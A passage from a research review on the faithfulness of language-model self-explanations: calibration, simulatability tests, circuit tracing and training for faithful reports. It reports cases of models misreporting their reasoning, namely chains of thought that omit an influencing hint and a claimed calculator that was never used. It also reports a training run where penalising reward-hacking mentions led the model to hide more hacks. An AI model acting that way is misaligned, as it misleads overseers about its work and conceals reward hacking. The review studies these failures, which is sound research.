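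In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the same reward formula on factual questions. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly. They conclude from the model's internal activity that training sharpened an existing confidence signal. If they are right, Podolak and Verma's claim that models have no such signal is too strong as a general rule.

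Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write the marker "uncertain" in the middle of its reasoning. The rewards were:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

With these rewards, writing the marker raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a right answer is below about 57%. After training, the marker appeared in 58.7% of replies with wrong answers, up from 38.0%. Apart from a penalty for overuse, the reward depends only on whether the marker appears and whether the final answer is right, so a model would get the same reward for putting it next to a sound step. The paper describes the marker as flagging risky steps, but it is better evidence of doubt about the answer than of which step is wrong.

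### Confidence in the explanation itself

A model can state well-calibrated confidence in its answers and still explain them unfaithfully. Suppose a model follows a professor's suggestions, which are right 90% of the time. It could correctly state 90% confidence while its chain of thought gives other reasons for each answer and never mentions the professor. The rewards described above would not penalise this omission, because they check only the answer.

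A model's stated confidence is a kind of self-explanation, and it may change in response to things that have no bearing on the answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models' reports about their own states changed with the wording of the context even when nothing relevant to the task had changed. It proposes testing confidence the same way, by adding a meaningless message such as "calibration complete" and checking whether the stated figure changes. If it does, the figure is probably responding to the message's wording, but an unchanged figure could still be wrong.

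A model's willingness to criticise itself is no better a guide. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing and later explained their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and 68 of its 114 used a form of the word "stereotype". Yet in separate sessions it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgment.

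None of these studies checks whether a model's stated confidence in the faithfulness of its explanation is calibrated. The word-list prompt from Tanneru and colleagues comes closest to asking the right question, but they did not compare each stated figure with a test of that list. Researchers could ask a model how likely its answer is to change if someone redacts the words it listed, then redact them and run it again. If the model is calibrated, then over many questions its answers should change about 80% of the time when it says 80%. For a chain of thought, the model could estimate the chance that altering a particular step would change its answer.

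## Which explanation better predicts how the model will answer other questions?

If an explanation describes how a model reached one answer, it should help people predict the model's answers to similar questions. Researchers can therefore compare word lists and chains of thought by how much each improves those predictions. In the most direct comparison so far, chains of thought improved predictions far more than the single most important word did. However, an outside method chose that word, and most of the chains' benefit came from information about the task rather than about the particular model.

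### Predicting a second answer

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs. The observer can be a person or another language model. The observer gets a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a second question, once without the explanation and once with it.

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

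Suppose the second question is the peaches problem with 18 peaches for Jake instead of 17. An observer who reads the chain of thought will predict 29. Most observers would have predicted 29 without it, so it doesn't improve their predictions even if it is accurate. The word list omitted both numbers, so an observer who took it literally would predict 28 again and would probably be wrong.

### Early results

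In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to free-text explanations. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

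On yes/no questions from StrategyQA, human annotators used each explanation to infer the model's answers to other questions. For GPT-4, their inferences matched the model's actual answers 81.1% of the time with chains of thought and 83.9% with explanations written after the answer. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 77.3% and 76.8%. Chen and colleagues considered these rates low for questions with two possible answers. They also found almost no correlation between how plausible an explanation seemed to people and how well it predicted the model's answers.

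The study didn't test predictions without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt. The reported percentages also cover only the questions for which annotators thought the explanation implied an answer. For StrategyQA, that was fewer than 60% of the generated questions.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations helped GPT-4 predict how two small models would answer questions on subjects such as moral dilemmas and hiring. For each prediction, GPT-4 received ten similar questions with the small model's answers, either with or without explanations. On average, neither the models' written explanations nor word-importance scores from two external methods improved its predictions.

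### Reasoning, sentences and words compared

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared chains of thought with explanations that list the most important sentences and words. It used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia passages. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. Some questions have no answer in the passage, and the correct response to those is "NA". Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B answered both questions, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's second answer.

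An external attribution method based on SHAP identified the sentence and word that most influenced each first answer. A fixed template then turned them into an explanation, for example that the most important word was "Arthur". The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
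|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Top sentence and word, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

For Llama, the chain of thought corrected 332 predictions and spoiled 43, while the top word corrected 58 and spoiled 62.

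In one case where the chain helped, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. In its chain for the first question, the model had noted that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. With that chain, GPT-5-mini predicted "NA", which was the model's actual answer.

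In one case, reading the chain made GPT-5-mini's prediction worse. The second question asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür, and GPT-5-mini at first correctly predicted that the model would answer El Temür. It then read in the chain that El Temür had supposedly poisoned a different man, Kusala, and changed its prediction to "NA". A careful reader would give that answer if the passage named no killer of Tugh Temür, but the model had still answered El Temür.

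### Did the explanations just reveal the passage?

The main text of the June study describes the observer, GPT-5-mini, as seeing the passage, but the prompts in the appendix don't include the passage. If those prompts are complete, GPT-5-mini was predicting answers about a passage it hadn't seen, which would explain a guess like 1890. Any explanation that quoted or summarised the passage could then help, whether or not it described how the model being explained had reached its answer. A sentence can convey much more of the passage than a single word like "Arthur".

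The choice of sentence mattered: for Llama, the top sentence added 16.9 points, while randomly chosen sentences added only 4.5. But when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the observer for Llama, the top sentence added only 3.9 points, while the chain of thought still added 17.9. Adding the top word to the top sentence also nearly halved Llama's gain, even though the explanation still contained the whole sentence. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from how GPT-5-mini responds to particular wordings.

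Hong and Roth also trained a smaller model to imitate the three models' answers, with or without their explanations. The smaller model could read the passage when it answered the second question. Adding the top sentence to its training changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. Adding chains of thought raised accuracy by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. For Mistral, explanations written after the answer helped slightly more, adding 4.3 points. These results fit the suspicion that the top sentence had helped mainly by revealing the passage, but learning from explanations is a different task from reading them.

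The study doesn't show how useful a model's own word list would be, because an external method chose the words and the explanations included at most three of them, without scores. Even three words added less than one point on average. Single words can't show how parts of a text work together. A full list with scores might do better, and so might a list for a task like judging film reviews, where single words carry more of the meaning.

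### Predictions by people

Chains of thought have no clear advantage over explanations written after the answer when the questions come without a passage to convey. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) used StrategyQA, whose questions depend on general knowledge. With a weaker language model as the observer, chains of thought added 30.2 points and explanations written after the answer added 31.5. With a stronger observer, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points.

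People gained much less from the explanations. In the same study, 28 participants predicted 61.4% of GPT-4's answers correctly before seeing its explanations and 63.4% afterwards. The difference is 14 predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned correct predictions because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

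### Results for newer models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions described a person and asked for a prediction, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The second question in each pair usually came from another real record that differed in one or two features, such as age. Five language models acted as observers.

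They used real records partly because invented questions can test knowledge that the explanation doesn't cover. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer also has to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs.

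Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Because a high starting accuracy leaves less room for improvement, Mayne and colleagues also report a normalised gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
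| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |

These results are consistent with the negative conclusion from 2023. With explanations, the observers were right 70% to 82% of the time, no better than Chen and colleagues' annotators on StrategyQA. The newer result looks positive because it includes a baseline. The tasks differ, but both studies are consistent with the view that explanations help on average and still often lead to wrong predictions.

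All five observers were wrong after reading the explanation for 6% to 15% of predictions, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although some observers may have been wrong without them too. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue straight and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. The average normalised gain was 6.0% on moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset.

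A model's stated confidence may also indicate how good its explanation is. In the study, explanations added 11.9 points when the model had stated high confidence, 10.2 when medium and 4.5 when low, even though the more confident answers were not more accurate. The difference between high and medium confidence was consistent for the closed models but not for the smaller open ones.

The study compared two kinds of written explanation from the Qwen 3 models, but it did not test word lists. The explanations in the models' replies were more useful to observers than the raw chains of thought, which were more than five times as long. Mayne and colleagues suggest this is partly because the prompt for the reply asked for the important features. When a question consists of a few named features, an account of which ones mattered may be especially useful to an observer.

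### Would another model's explanation work as well?

If explanations help because they reveal something about a particular model, an explanation from a different model should help less. In the June study, Llama's chains of thought added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers, and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. This comparison is slightly unfair because some models are easier to predict than others, so it is better to keep the predicted model the same and vary which model wrote the chain of thought.

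| Model being predicted | Gain from its own chain | Gain from the other two models' chains |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 19.0 (Mistral), 22.8 (Qwen) |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 16.3 (Llama), 17.4 (Qwen) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.3 | 20.1 (Llama), 21.8 (Mistral) |

The model's own chain was always the most useful, but on average the other models' chains provided about 87% to 94% of its gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage or the task that any of the three models could have supplied.

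In a stricter version of this test, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. They also excluded observers from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation, in case related models understood each other's explanations better. The models' own explanations gave normalised gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, depending on the family, and the replacements gave 28.0% to 33.2%. The advantage of the models' own explanations was 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, or roughly half a point to just over one point of ordinary accuracy.

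In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's emphasised low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. A second question described a similar employee who was better educated and had been there longer. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's answer to this question correctly when they used its own explanation and incorrectly when they used Claude's.

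The advantage was statistically significant in all five families, and Mayne and colleagues interpret it as privileged self-knowledge. It suggests that the explanations contain something specific to the model. But the same parameters produce both the explanation and the second answer, so a learned association between short tenure and leaving could shape both, even if the explanation isn't based on how the model reached its first answer.

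### Why a useful explanation need not describe the computation

A correct description of a task can let an observer predict a capable model's answers even if the model works in a different way. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds is incomplete, but an observer could still use it to predict the model's answers to other sums, as long as the model added correctly. Similarly, Mills and colleagues point out that a text that teaches calculus would help an observer predict the answers of a model that usually gets calculus questions right, even if the text's writer knew nothing about the model. They therefore used only questions without objectively correct answers.

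Observers may also ignore the explanation and answer the question themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of small text classifiers on test sets where half of those outputs were wrong. An observer who always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, observers who knew only the task and the category names scored above 70%, so they must have shared many of the classifiers' mistakes. LIME word scores and written reasons both did little to improve their predictions. A separate language model wrote the reasons, so they could have revealed how the classifiers worked only by coincidence.

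An explanation can also help by correcting an observer's mistaken assumptions. In Mayne and colleagues' study, observers often assumed that a changed detail would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. How much an explanation helps also depends on the observer. The two strongest observers gained only about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 to 12.

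Conversely, a faithful explanation can fail to help people predict a model's answers. Chen and colleagues note that a model's raw parameters describe its computation perfectly, but nobody could predict an answer by reading them. A low score can therefore mean that an explanation is inaccurate, that it is hard to use, or that the observer could already predict the answers.

The test reveals more about a model when the model's answers are hard to guess from the question alone. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the model's errors and using unfamiliar or difficult tasks. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) selects questions on which the model's behaviour surprises the observer. Planted hints could provide such questions. If a professor's suggestion changed a model's answer, the second question could be the same question without the suggestion.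 An observer who trusted a chain of thought that never mentioned the professor would wrongly expect the same answer again.

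## Can models observe their own computation, and can training improve their reports?

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers even if the model has no special access to its own computation. To test for such access, researchers compare explanations with measurements made inside the model, or check whether a model can explain its own behavior better than another model can. In the cases studied so far, models' descriptions of their computation often differ from the measurements. Training can make these reports pass more tests, but much of the improvement could come from better guesses rather than access to the computation.

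### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The earlier example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 comes from a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic. They broke the model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to a recognisable property of the text, and followed how each feature influenced later ones. Two pathways ran in parallel:

- One pathway estimated the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
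- The other worked out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model answered 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. It said it had used the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. That account is partly right, since one pathway did combine the 6 and the 9, but it leaves out the estimate of 92, and the pathways the researchers traced contain no carried 1.

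The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through different processes. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe the method taught in school.

They also tested whether the last-digit features affect the output. The same features are active when the model predicts the year of a journal article from the volume number, for example, volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. When they replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

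Other models seem to add in related ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including one for the last digit of the sum. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes largely independent circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and separate mechanisms that probably handle carrying. The school method would describe such a model better, although it would still suggest a sequence of steps, and the circuits may work in parallel.

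The Anthropic researchers used the same tracing method on three chains of thought. When Haiku was asked for the square root of 0.64, its internal activity matched the calculation it wrote. When it was asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation. When the prompt suggested an answer to the cosine problem, the model worked backwards from that answer. Changing the suggestion changed the chain's final answer, while the square-root chain reached the right answer regardless.

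So a chain of thought can match the computation, at least for a step the model can do. These examples don't show how often that happens, because the researchers chose cases where their method worked well, and the traces leave out part of the computation.

### Looking for the explanation inside the model

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) check explanations against internal activity on a larger scale. They tested four small and medium-sized models, which answered first and explained afterwards. Some of the questions required two steps. For example, to name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. The check works as follows:

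1. A second language model reads the explanation and picks out the middle step, such as "Ingmar Bergman".
2. An interpretation method called Patchscopes translates the first model's internal states into words. The researchers apply it to the states at the end of the film's name, where earlier work had found that models resolve the middle step.
3. The explanation counts as faithful if the middle step it names appears in at least one of those translations.

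The table covers only the questions that each model answered correctly, apart from the column for accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Explanation names the correct middle step | Correct middle step found inside | Middle step named in the explanation found inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
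| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

The explanations named the correct middle step more often than the researchers found it inside the model using Patchscopes. A model might have linked *Persona* directly with Sweden and produced "Bergman" only when it wrote the explanation. Bhan and colleagues also suggest such shortcuts. But Patchscopes may miss a middle step that is present, and finding "Bergman" inside the model doesn't prove that the model used it to reach "Sweden".

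For classification tasks, the researchers tested whether the concepts in an explanation affected the answer. They estimated the direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to a concept such as "business", removed it, and measured how much the answer's probability changed.

faithfulness = (named concepts that affected the answer) / (all named concepts)

On news articles that the models classified correctly, average faithfulness scores were 55% for Gemma 2 2B, 96% for the 9B version and 74% for the 27B version. On legal documents, all three Gemma models scored between 53% and 59%, while Mistral 7B scored 95%. Faithfulness did not rise steadily with model size. The formula also doesn't count omissions, so an explanation that named one relevant concept and left out a decisive hint would score 100%.

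Bhan and colleagues then tried to improve the explanations without further training. They found a direction in the models' internal states that partly distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and shifted the states in that direction while the models wrote. This made 9% to 11% of the unfaithful two-step explanations faithful by their measure. Shifting the states away from a direction associated with hallucination worked almost as well, at 9% to 10%. The intervention may therefore have made the explanations more factually accurate in general, and some of them more faithful as a result.

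### Would another model do just as well?

If a model has access to its own computation, it should explain itself better than an equally capable outsider can. As described earlier, Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage of this kind in ordinary explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the same advantage in models trained to explain themselves.

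They trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received a feature's internal representation as if it were a word in the prompt, and learned to say what kind of text activates that feature. For example, the right description of a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be "city names". They kept the original Llama 3.1 8B fixed, so when it "explained itself", a trained copy was describing the original.

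The table gives two scores out of 100. One measures how well the descriptions matched reference descriptions of features left out of training. The other measures how well the descriptions predicted the model's activity when the researchers supplied whole internal states instead of single features.

| Model that wrote the descriptions | Match with reference | Prediction of activity |
|---|---|---|
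| Llama 3.1 8B (same model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after alignment | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No trained model: description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B did much better than Qwen3 8B and the far larger Llama 3.1 70B, but its close relatives did about as well. Both of the 70B model's scores rose considerably with "alignment", which means first learning to convert Llama 3.1 8B's internal states into the 70B model's format. The advantage therefore seems to come from having the same internal format as the model being explained, which its close relatives also share.

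This access is real, but it is narrow because the researchers supplied the internal state and asked the model about it. A model explaining an answer in ordinary use has to find the relevant states on its own.

In a task closer to word importance, Li and colleagues also trained models to predict whether removing part of the prompt, such as "Hint: B", would change the answer, and to what. They obtained the correct answers by removing the text and running the original model again. Here too, they report that models learned to predict the effects on themselves better than other models did. However, a copy of the model could succeed by working out how it would answer the shortened prompt, which requires knowledge of its own habits but not observation of how the original answer came about.

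### Training a model to name the most influential word

Nobody has perfectly faithful explanations to train on, but experiments can supply explanations that are probably better than the model's own. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with Tulu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Their three tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, classifying news by topic, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

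1. The model classifies a text, such as "I hate waking up early."
2. A program gives each word an occlusion score, replacing the word with a redaction marker instead of deleting it.
3. The word with the highest score, here "hate", becomes the target explanation.
4. The model trains on 50,000 such examples, each containing its own answer and not the correct one. Another 10,000 examples from its original training help it to keep its other skills.

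They then applied the redaction check to new texts. An explanation passed if redacting the word it named changed the model's answer. As a control, they trained other copies of the model only to give correct answers.

| Model | Task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on influential words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | Tweets | 12.0% | 12.6% | 30.0% |
| Tulu 2 7B | Sentence pairs | 19.9% | 16.1% | 45.7% |
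| Tulu 2 7B | News | 24.8% | 12.7% | 19.9% |
| Tulu 2 13B | Tweets | 14.0% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
| Tulu 2 13B | Sentence pairs | 17.7% | 18.2% | 29.9% |
| Tulu 2 13B | News | 18.5% | 9.9% | 28.1% |

The trained model's pass rate of 30% was close to the highest possible, assuming that the test tweets were similar to the training tweets. In a sample of 1,000 training tweets, redacting the word that the program had chosen changed the 7B model's answer only 34.2% of the time. The program had picked the word whose removal hurt the answer most, so with just two possible answers, no other single word should do better. In most tweets, then, no single word determined the answer.

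Some of the improvement carried over to other formats and tasks. When the models could list any number of words, the 7B model's pass rate for tweets rose from 21.6% to 45.1%. Longer lists pass more easily, but the trained models also did better when Doi and colleagues compared lists of the same length. The 13B model, trained to list words for tweets, also improved by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news. Without training on either task, it became better at redacting tweets and at rewriting them to reverse the verdict.

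Training also changed the answers. Doi and colleagues say that accuracy remained adequate for their tests, but after training to list words, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 75% to 53% on news and from 76% to 69% on sentence pairs. If the answers also became less stable, redacting a word would change them more often, which could explain part of the gain on sentence pairs. This explanation is less likely for tweets, where accuracy rose from 74% to 80%.

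### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

Free-text explanations have no single correct wording, so it is harder to write examples for a model to copy. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead. They inserted something into a question, either an odd word such as "tutorially" or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is C", and checked whether it changed the model's answer. The model then wrote 16 explanations of its new answer, and each received a reward:

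| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Insertion didn't change the answer | 0 | 1 |

Training made explanations with above-average rewards more likely. The insertion changed the answer in exactly half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would get only half of the possible reward.

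The table shows phi-CCT, the correlation between mentioning an insertion and being influenced by it. "Familiar" means new questions from the datasets used in training.

| Insertion | Model | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Word | Qwen3 8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
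| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Hint | Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

On familiar datasets, training helped in all four cases. On new datasets, only Qwen3 with hints improved a lot, and the models trained on inserted words improved little.

Cheah and colleagues also suggest that Llama learned a general rule, citing a phi-CCT of 0.178 on hints after training on inserted words. In their results table, however, that score is 0.057, barely above the untrained model's 0.038. The 0.178 is for the reverse, training on hints and testing on inserted words.

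The reward depends on a program that looks for forms of the inserted word, so it can miss a good explanation. In one example, Qwen3 had to judge whether a woman posing as a soccer player was "smilingly doing a shoot". Adding "smilingly" changed its answer from yes to maybe. Before training, the model explained that the first sentence hadn't mentioned smiling. That seems a fair account of the change, but the program recorded no mention of the inserted word. A version trained on hints gave almost the same explanation but included "smilingly", and it passed.

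Another weakness is that Cheah and colleagues measured only once, before training, which insertions changed the answer. The model's answers may have changed during training, so some rewards may have reflected what influenced the original model. They acknowledge this and suggest measuring the influence again at each step.

### A penalty that taught silence

Training can also unintentionally make reports less accurate. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task properly.

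According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in the forum thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Meanwhile, signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those signs, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

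In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, such terms stayed about as frequent throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to avoid them. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

Google's penalty and the reward from Cheah and colleagues both depended on what the model wrote, but they encouraged opposite behaviour. A model could do better under Google's penalty by taking a shortcut and leaving it out of its reasoning. With the reward from Cheah and colleagues, leaving out an influence lowered the model's score, because the researchers had measured that influence separately. Measuring an influence is practical when the researchers inserted the word or hint themselves, but much harder when nobody knows the influence exists.

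### Self-observation or a better theory?

A model could pass any of these tests by learning a good theory of what usually affects answers like its own. In "I hate waking up early", almost any sentiment classifier would depend on "hate". Doi and colleagues' trained model named different kinds of words for different tasks, such as "hate" and "can't" for tweets and "Iraq" and "Google" for news, which they take as a sign that it hadn't learned a fixed trick. But a person who had never seen the model might well choose the same words.

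Training the 7B model on the words that most influenced the 13B model could test this. If its explanations improved just as much, the training would have taught it about tweets and classifiers in general. A smaller improvement would mean that some of the original gain depended on information about the 7B model itself. Li and colleagues compared models in a similar way, but Doi and colleagues did not.

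The results from Cheah and colleagues also fit the idea of a learned theory. In a separate experiment, they trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. On familiar datasets, Qwen3's replies correlated with the truth at 0.55 for words and 0.59 for hints, but on new datasets the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.13. A model that could observe its own decisions should still be able to do so on new datasets.

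A simple rule could explain Qwen3's success at mentioning hints on new datasets, even if the model can't observe its own computation. The hints always suggested a wrong answer, and the model could see its own answer when it wrote the explanation, so it could do well by mentioning the hint whenever its answer matched the suggestion. No such rule works for a word like "tutorially", and the models did poorly with such words on new datasets.

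A stricter test would change what the model relies on after it has learned to explain itself. Researchers could train it to classify messages by an arbitrary word, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup example, without showing it any explanations that mention the word. A model with access to its own computation should start naming "Posting", while one that relied on a theory would probably keep naming words about religion.

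A theory of how models usually decide is most likely to fail when a model decides in an unusual way, which is also when a user most needs an accurate explanation.
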